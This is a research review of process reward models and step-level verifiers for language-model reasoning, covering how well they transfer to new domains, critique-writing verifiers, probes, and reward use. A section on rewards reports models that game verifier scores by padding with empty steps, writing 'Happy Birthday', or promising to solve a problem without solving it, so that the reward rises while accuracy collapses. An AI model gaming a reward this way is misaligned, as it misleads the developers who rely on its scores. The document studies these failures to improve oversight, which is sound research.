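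Universal-PRM-7B and VersaPRM received the same help with thresholds, so they are the fairest pair to compare. They performed about equally in the four sciences, even though VersaPRM had trained on all of them and the questions came from MMLU-Pro, the source of its training data. It may have seen some of the questions before. VersaPRM led by more than 10 points in logic, which it had not trained on except perhaps through some philosophy questions. The original study had no test on a subject left out of training, and the logic result is the closest substitute. It suggests that varied training can help with unfamiliar tasks, but the two PRMs differ in more than their training subjects, so variety may not be the only cause.

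Sun and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. The four best PRMs located, on average, 26% of logical errors but only 19% of knowledge errors, which come from a false belief about the subject. The four best prompted models located 45% of logical errors and 47% of knowledge errors. VersaPRM missed almost 70% of the knowledge errors, about as many as the mathematics PRM with 72 billion parameters. This fits the idea that a verifier needs much the same knowledge as whoever or whatever solves the problem. *GPRM* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a PRM with 4 billion parameters. The PRM scored 0.71 on mathematics and 0.65 on programming, but only 0.58 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Six other reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters, scored between 0.53 and 0.59 on GPQA.

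### Training on formally checked steps

If mathematics PRMs fail because they learned patterns specific to mathematics, training on pure logic might teach them more general ones. FoVer, a formally checked training set by Kamoi and colleagues, has 40,000 steps, half from formal logic and half from formal proofs about school-level word problems. Half of the 40,000 steps are wrong, and language models made these errors themselves.

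The researchers trained PRMs from two language models and compared each PRM with the untrained model in the same role. Except in the last row, the table gives the accuracy of the answers chosen from seven candidates.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Logic in ordinary language | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Mathematics | 53.0 → 54.7 | 64.8 → 66.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
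| Schedules, tracking objects, sorting words | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics | 56.8 → 54.8 | 58.0 → 60.4 |
| AUROC for wrong steps in ProcessBench | 67.4 → 77.3 | 75.9 → 85.8 |

Both models' AUROC improved by 9.9 points on human-labelled mathematics, which is the clearest evidence of transfer from formal to ordinary language. VeriBound gives no usable guarantee for this transfer. Evidence of transfer to other tasks depends heavily on the base model. With Llama, the formally trained PRM gained 6 to 8 points on two groups of unfamiliar tasks and beat two PRMs trained on mathematics, but with Qwen it gained at most 1 point on the same tasks. Neither model changed significantly on the MMLU-Pro questions, which is unsurprising because logic exercises contain no facts about law or health.

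A PRM trained on formal labels may also learn to be stricter than people. One solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step without making the answer wrong. The untrained Llama model scored the step 1.00, and the formally trained one scored it 0.68.

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) takes step labels from planning problems written in a formal language. Adding these labels to mathematics data raised F1 more on biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic than on mathematics. Sun and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Across their nine subjects, the planning-trained PRM averaged 28.8, against 26.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was apparently its starting point. The FoVer version of Qwen averaged 23.5. It scored 22.7 on deduction problems in ordinary language, the type closest to FoVer's logic exercises, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored almost the same, 22.2.

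### Why symbolic training seemed to transfer so weakly

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, also trained Llama 3.1 8B on symbolic logic, but the result in mathematics looks much worse. They start from a correct chain of deductions and insert an error at a chosen step. For example, if exactly one of two statements is true and the first is false, the altered step concludes that the second is also false. A program recomputes the later steps from the altered one, and a language model translates both chains into ordinary prose. The model's average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 19.2 after training on 20,000 examples.

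Much of the contrast with FoVer comes from the choice of metric. F1 can be very low even for a model that ranks steps fairly well. Jia and colleagues reproduce figures showing that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, used as a critic, finds 41.9% of the first errors in the MATH part of ProcessBench but accepts only 2.7% of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 5.1. Yet Kamoi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 67.4 for the untrained Llama model, well above chance.

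F1 could therefore rise substantially even if training did nothing but make the model less strict. If Llama found 30% of the first errors and passed 20% of the correct solutions, its F1 would be 24, slightly more than the 21.3 that Chi and Wang's trained PRM reached on MATH. Without an AUROC, we can't tell how much their training improved the ranking of steps.

The two methods look closer when measured by F1. Sun and colleagues report 51.5 on ProcessBench for the FoVer version of Qwen 2.5 7B, and Jia and colleagues report 32.6 for the untrained model used as a critic. The gain of about 19 points is not much larger than Chi and Wang's 15, though the base models differ and the untrained Qwen model had a different prompt.

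The training problems also differ. Half of FoVer's steps come from proofs about school mathematics, while Chi and Wang used none. When Kamoi and colleagues trained Llama only on the logic half, its accuracy at choosing GSM8K answers fell from 87.6% to 86.8%. Training only on the proofs raised it to 90.4%. These differences are uncertain with 250 questions, but they suggest that training on logic alone helps little with mathematics, and that FoVer transfers to mathematics partly because its training data already includes some.

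Training on artificial errors may be a further handicap. Over half of Chi and Wang's errors confuse one logical connective with another, such as "and" with "or", which is a rare mistake in algebra problems. Another 5.9% are steps that repeat an established fact, which the training data counts as errors even though restating a result is not a mistake in mathematics. Zeng and colleagues had a language model write 73,829 errors into correct traces, but adding these to VersaPRM's training data did not significantly improve it.

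The amount of data is a less likely explanation. Chi and Wang's 20,000 examples probably contain more than FoVer's 40,000 steps, since their test chains had seven to ten steps each. However, adding more of the same data raised F1 from 10.0 after 5,000 examples to 19.2 after 20,000, so the method may not have reached its limit.

Chi and Wang's PRM raised the average accuracy of answers chosen from eight candidates on seven benchmarks of logic and language. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% with Llama and from 56.7% to 61.5% with Qwen. They report that the PRM also beat majority voting, but the Llama comparison is unreliable. They give voting's average as 57.4%, but the seven results they list for it average 60.9%, which is higher than the PRM's 59.1%. One of those results is also impossible, because it exceeds the share of questions for which any candidate was correct.

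### Verifiers that write out a critique

A critique-writing verifier, unlike an ordinary PRM, works through the solution in words before judging it, so it can recall a fact or redo a calculation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches under matched conditions in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, training an outcome version and a process version of each.

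To train the verifiers that write critiques, the researchers had a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, write sample critiques and kept those whose verdicts matched the known labels. The trained verifier ends each critique with "yes" or "no", and its score is the average probability of "yes" over several critiques (10 for the MMLU-Pro traces).

With human labels in mathematics, the usual expectations held. Process scoring beat outcome scoring, and writing a critique beat both. With the noisier labels of the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, the order changed:

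| Verifier | Mathematics | 14 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the outcome | Worst | About equal to step scoring |
| Scores the steps (PRM) | Better than outcome scoring | About equal to outcome scoring |
| Critiques the outcome | Best, by a small margin | Best |
| Critiques the steps | Close to the best | Worst |

Lee and colleagues then applied the verifiers trained on MMLU-Pro to three other question sets. Outcome critiques did best on GPQA. On medical and legal examinations, both kinds of critique clearly beat both kinds of scoring. MMLU-Pro includes health and law, so these tests changed the source of the questions more than the subject.

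Critique-writing verifiers also depended less on data from other subjects. When the researchers trained a separate verifier for each subject, the scoring verifiers became much less accurate than their 14-subject versions, while the critique-writing ones lost little accuracy and sometimes improved. Each single-subject verifier had far less training data, so it's unclear whether the scoring verifiers got worse because their data was less varied or because there was less of it. Either way, writing critiques seems to make better use of the base model's existing knowledge, which helps in fields with few labels.

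Step critiques did badly partly because of how the researchers chose the training examples. They kept a step critique only if its verdicts on all steps up to the first error matched the labels. Long solutions rarely passed this filter, so the verifier trained mostly on short ones. It tended to gain less in subjects where the lengths of training and test solutions differed more (correlation of −0.63 over 14 subjects). Looser filtering and better labels kept more solutions but did not improve the result.

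Lee and colleagues also blame the length of the solutions. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the error of step-based scores grows at least in proportion to length. Consistent with this, the gain from step critiques across the 14 subjects fell as solutions got longer (a correlation of −0.61), but the gain from ordinary PRMs was almost unrelated to length (−0.06).

Their measure of success also puts process verifiers at a disadvantage because it counts only the final answer. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, and both process versions did especially badly on these. A PRM that flags the wrong step in such a solution is working correctly, but the measure penalizes it for rejecting a right answer. That penalty makes sense when the PRM is used to choose answers, but not when it is used to supervise reasoning, because the solution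 should then be rejected.

The outcome verifiers' accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers replaced a solution's intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and left the ending alone. The verifiers must therefore have used the reasoning as well as the final answer.

On the MMLU-Pro traces, outcome critiques took 0.057 seconds per solution, more than 100 times as long as scores. That delay may be acceptable for a single legal opinion but not for millions of traces during training.

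The prompted models in Sun and colleagues' benchmark were not trained as verifiers, but outside mathematics they often matched or beat PRMs, which were. Qwen 3 8B averaged 34.5 over the nine subjects, about the same as VersaPRM and 8 points above Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was 14 points ahead of Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the 72-billion-parameter PRM in mathematics but almost 13 points better elsewhere. The prompted models typically erred by flagging a correct step too early, while the PRMs more often missed the error altogether.

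The benefit of extra reasoning varied by model and domain. When Qwen 3 8B could think at length before judging, its F1 rose by 16.4 points in mathematics but by only 5.3 in science and logic. GPT-5.5 improved by 7.4 points in mathematics and 8.8 in science and logic. More time lets a small model redo a calculation, but it won't supply a fact about biology that the model never learned.

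## Reusing a verifier to select answers and to train models

Suppose a model writes 10,000 reasoning steps, 5% of them wrong, and a reviewer wants to catch 95% of the errors, or 475 of 500. In the verifier's training domain, catching that many means also flagging 40% of the correct steps, or 3,800, so the reviewer reads 4,275 steps. In a new domain, catching the same share of errors raises the false positive rate to 90%, and the reviewer reads 9,025 steps. Reading in random order would take about 9,500 steps to find 475 errors, so the verifier saves only 5% of the work in the new domain.

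A reviewer with a fixed amount of time would miss errors instead. In the toy model, the two false positive rates correspond to AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.60. If the reviewer still read only 4,275 steps in the new domain, starting with the most suspicious, they would find about 280 errors, down from 475. Reading the same number of steps at random would find 214.

### Choosing among answers

A verifier that selects answers only has to rank the candidates for one problem, but it can't help unless at least one of them is correct. Ni and colleagues tested answer selection with ReProbe, their small probe that detected errors in plans after training on mathematics. In the best-of-N test, Qwen 3 8B generated ten solutions to each mathematics or question-answering problem and five to each planning problem.

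They also tried beam search, which uses the verifier at every step. The model keeps five partial solutions, writes five possible next steps for each, and continues with the five highest-scoring of the 25 results. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, using the ReProbe and the PRM with the best detection scores.

| Method | Mathematics | Trips | Meetings | Calendar | StrategyQA | ScienceQA |
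|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 87.4 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 23.5 | 86.8 | 92.7 |
| Best-of-N, PRM | 89.2 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 26.5 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Best-of-N, ReProbe | 89.7 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| Best-of-N, perfect choice | 98.8 | 36.2 | 16.0 | 60.5 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| Beam search, PRM | 92.4 | 13.1 | – | 41.5 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Beam search, ReProbe | 90.7 | 15.6 | – | 40.5 | 91.2 | 92.8 |

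In best-of-N selection, ReProbe added 2.3 points in mathematics, its training domain, and an average of 2.5 points in other domains. Perfect selection would have added 11.4 and 18.7 points respectively, so ReProbe achieved 20% of the possible gain in mathematics and 13% elsewhere. Gains of a few points are typical. VersaPRM, for example, added 3.7 points outside mathematics.

Most of ReProbe's lead over the PRM came from trip planning, where it picked a correct plan for 42 of 320 trips and the PRM did so for 23. For 204 of the trips, all five of the smaller model's plans were wrong, so no verifier could have picked a correct one. The larger Qwen 3 14B solved 38.7% of the trips at the first attempt, more than the smaller model would have solved with a perfect verifier choosing among its five plans.

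Beam search guided by a verifier can reduce accuracy in a new domain. With the PRM, accuracy fell below that of a single attempt by almost 8 points on StrategyQA and 9 on ScienceQA, a loss that ReProbe avoided. A verifier that wrongly rejects a sound step during a search removes every solution that would have followed from it, while in best-of-N it only chooses among finished solutions. Even in mathematics, beam search did not always help. On the MATH dataset, it was less accurate with every verifier than a single attempt, which scored 92.4%.

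Verifiers that detected errors well did not reliably choose good answers. Ni and colleagues trained four versions of ReProbe, and the one in the table had the highest AUPR outside mathematics but the lowest best-of-N accuracy there. The four accuracies were within 1.3 points of one another, so their order may be due to chance. The mismatch was clearer with Qwen 3 1.7B on ScienceQA, where ReProbe detected wrong steps better than any PRM in the comparison, but choosing answers by its scores solved 45.9% of the questions, compared with 48.3% for a single attempt.

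For that model, a method without labels worked much better outside mathematics. Choosing the solution the model had rated most probable solved an average of 55.3% of the two question-answering sets, compared with 48.9% for ReProbe. With Phi-4, ReProbe's choices on these sets were exactly as accurate as single attempts. ReProbe's advantage in selecting answers outside mathematics comes mainly from its results with Qwen 3 8B. Yuan and colleagues' probe had also failed to select answers reliably.

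### What new labels cost

If new labels are cheap, a developer can train a verifier for each domain instead of relying on transfer. Ni and colleagues report that training ReProbe for one model took about $200 worth of labels and 4 GPU-hours. Elsewhere they say that labelling the same number of traces with DeepSeek-R1 cost more than $2,000, and they don't explain the difference. For about 32,000 traces, the first figure works out to about 0.6 cents per trace and the second to more than 6 cents. Human labels would cost far more, because at six steps per trace and one minute per step, the work would take about 3,200 hours.

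This approach takes little work only when every problem has a known correct answer. VersaPRM's automatic labelling had the same requirement. For an open legal question, experts would have to examine the reasoning steps.

A new domain may also need a new definition of a step. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that steps in a mathematical derivation differ greatly from steps in a program's execution. They give this as one reason why PRMs generalise less well than verifiers that judge only outcomes.

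*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) proposes scoring steps without collecting labels, by comparing the probability that a model assigns to a step after reinforcement learning with the probability that the original model assigns. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio, so if training raises the probability from 5% to 20%, the score is the logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. A positive score means that training made the step more likely, presumably because such steps tended to earn rewards. In tests on AI agents, these scores outperformed trained reward models on five benchmarks. But the method needs access to both models' probabilities, and its scores reflect whatever the original training rewarded. If the training rewarded only mathematics, the scores may not be informative about law.

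### Using a verifier on another model

A PRM needs only text, so Ni and colleagues could apply the same PRMs to the reasoning of four different models. A probe's weights apply to particular positions in one model's hidden states, and what each position represents depends on that model's training. Hidden states can also differ in size. They contain 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B and 5,120 in Qwen 2.5 14B, so a probe for one cannot process the other's. A graph verifier is also specific to one model because it uses transcoders trained for that model.

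Reuse is more plausible when one model descends from the other, since fine-tuning starts from the existing weights. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models. He applied each probe unchanged to two models fine-tuned from that base, one to follow instructions and the other on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

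The probes kept working even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°. In the toy model, a 30° turn would leave a detector with 87% of the separation between the two groups. On the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that newly trained probes achieved. Part of the turn was probably in directions that the old probes are not sensitive to.

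Changing the dataset reduced performance far more than changing the model did. On the base models, AUROC fell from 0.88–0.93 on XSTest to 0.67–0.84 on OR-Bench, another set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's lead over a text-only classifier shrank from 0.18 to 0.03.

These results may be too optimistic for error probes. A prompt is the same whichever model receives it, but an error probe is applied to reasoning that the new model wrote, possibly in a different style. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Probes for a text's authorship lost little accuracy when researchers moved them between base and post-trained models, if the probes used hidden states from the text itself. But at the last token, which many error probes use, even probes trained on the post-trained model worked less well than their base-model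 counterparts in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts.

The closest evidence for graph verifiers comes from sparse dictionaries, which, like transcoders, break activations into interpretable features. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which a dictionary from the base version of Mistral 7B worked almost perfectly on the chat version, while the same approach failed on an early Gemma model. He also cites Galichin and colleagues, who found that features stayed relevant after fine-tuning but activated in different patterns. CRV's classifier uses statistics about which features are active and how strongly, so this kind of change could make it unreliable even if every feature kept its meaning.

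### When the verifier's score is the reward

Training a model on a verifier's scores exposes faults that rarely matter when the verifier only selects answers. Suppose a verifier gives its highest score to a kind of nonsense that a model writes once in 1,000 attempts. With ten candidates per problem, the nonsense would appear in about 1% of problems. Reinforcement learning would reward it each time and could eventually make it the model's usual output. The verifier would then be working in a new domain, even if the subject stayed the same, because the model's reasoning would no longer resemble the traces on which the developers had measured the verifier's accuracy.

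In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe a model that learned to exploit a verifier's scores in mathematics. They trained a process reward model (PRM) on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues, then used its scores to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that point on. Ten harmless steps with scores of 0.5 add up to 5, so a model can increase its reward by adding steps that are easy to get right. The model learned to write preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. Training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training.

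Their remedy was to use the lowest future score instead of the sum, since extra steps cannot raise a minimum. With this rule, the PRM alone brought average accuracy on five benchmarks to 48.3%, the same as rewarding correct final answers, and needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach a given accuracy on one of the benchmarks. (The paper gives 49.3% for the PRM, but the five results it lists average 48.3%.)

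The rule only delayed the exploitation. Around step 270, the PRM's scores rose while accuracy fell sharply. In such cases the model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM scores text from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect whether a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this exploitation in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The 48.3% comes from the best saved version of the model, which a developer couldn't identify without known answers.

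Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of this gain came from one small competition set, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. That is a gain of only nine problems if the set has 40, so the evidence for stability is stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy. Using known answers did not always prevent collapse, however. In a run with doubled PRM rewards, the model began to repeat itself at length while still reaching correct answers, and training collapsed within five steps. The PRM did not penalise the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it.

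Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, obtained a faster failure with harder problems. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on questions from the AIME competition, using only a PRM's score as the reward:

| PRM | Reward after training | Accuracy | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | Above 0.8 | At most 3–4% | Elaborate but wrong solutions |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 1.0 | 0% | One sentence promising to solve the problem step by step |

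The Qwen PRM scored a solution by its lowest-scoring step, the same principle Cheng and colleagues recommend. That removes the incentive to pad solutions, but a model can still avoid low scores by making no mathematical claims. This PRM was among the best at finding errors on ProcessBench, so a good result on ordinary solutions does not show that a verifier is safe to use as a reward.

For the Skywork PRM, Tiwari and colleagues estimated how much of the gain in reward came from style. On new problems, training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording the solutions without changing their mathematics lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy stayed close to zero. The experiment was also a severe test, because a model that can solve almost none of its training problems produces very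 little sound reasoning for a PRM to reward.

Even reliable step rewards can have side effects. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and rewarded it for matching the calculations in reference solutions, so there was no learned verifier to exploit. Accuracy reached 63.7%, compared with 53.8% when they rewarded only the final answer. But on 45 questions they examined more closely, only 22% of the step-rewarded traces were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-only model, and the step-rewarded traces were also further from the reference length. The paper's abstract, however, describes them as more valid and closer to that length. With 90% of the reward for steps and 10% for the answer, accuracy was 61.1%, and 60% of the traces were well formed. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the other experiments,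 in which a small reward for correct answers also helped.

### What laboratories report

Developers have been wary of learned step-level rewards. According to Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1 report lists PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning only on tasks whose answers a program can check. The developers say this let them avoid a learned reward model, whose noise could have dominated training.

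DeepSeek later did train a model against a learned verifier, but the verifier gave each proof a single score instead of scoring its steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that writes an analysis of a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians graded the initial training examples. The verifier could get the score right while describing faults that did not exist, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the faults were real. This raised the average quality of the analyses, as judged by the checking model, from 0.85 to 0.96.

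They dealt with drift by updating the verifier as the proof-writing model improved. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent analyses, and the checking model reviewed any faults they reported. The proof received the lowest score supported by enough confirmed analyses. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof counted as correct. They sent unclear cases to human experts or left them out. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

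The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam examination, according to experts who graded its proofs. This is the best evidence that a learned verifier can remain useful as a reward, but it doesn't show that verifiers transfer between domains, because this one kept learning from the domain in which it was used. The automatic labels can also be wrong. If every analysis misses a fault, the faulty proof becomes a training example of a correct one.

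Shao and colleagues worked with proofs in ordinary language. A proof assistant such as Isabelle can check the logic of formal proofs of any length without a learned verifier. Transfer matters most in fields without such a checker, like law or medical diagnosis. The trip plans on which ReProbe did so well are a poor stand-in for these fields, because a short program could check a plan against the required dates and the list of flights.

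### Tests for a claim of reuse

Data from the held-out domain should not be used to train the verifier, choose its layer or threshold, or decide when to stop training. The held-out domain should also differ from the training domains at least as much as the intended use does.

Researchers should measure the verifier's lead over a text-only classifier in both the training domain and the new one, because this lead can shrink as much as it did in Tsatsos's experiment. They should also compare the verifier with a confidence score that needs no labels.

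**Base rates.** In the example at the start of this section, one flag in nine was a real error before the change of domain. If only 1% of steps in the new domain were wrong and the false positive rate stayed at 40%, one flag in 43 would be a real error. Studies of transfer should therefore report the share of wrong steps in both domains and the number of flags per real error.

**Recalibration on a small local sample.** Thresholds transfer badly between datasets. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and it caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. Ni and colleagues found a similar problem within mathematics when they used ReProbe to decide which steps to send to a PRM. A threshold of 0.3 saved 56% of the PRM's work on MATH without lowering AUPR, but the same threshold lowered AUPR from 0.301 to 0.234 on ProofNet.

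The number of errors in the local sample matters more than the number of steps. If 5% of steps are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 errors. A threshold that catches 95% of those 50 might catch 85% or 99% of all errors in the domain. If only 0.2% of steps are wrong, finding about 50 errors requires labelling 25,000 steps. Labelling all of the highest-scoring steps and a random selection of the rest would reduce the work, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

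A small sample may be enough to adjust a verifier's threshold but not to retrain the verifier. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on one set of four-option questions and applied them to GPQA. Further training on 19 GPQA questions left accuracy at 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and raised it only from 50.7% to 51.0% for GPT-OSS.

When a verifier's score is used as a training reward, one local sample is not enough to check the verifier, because the model's reasoning keeps changing. Developers need to label new traces periodically and compare the verifier's scores with the labels. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the scores kept rising as accuracy fell, so developers could not have detected the problem from the reward alone.
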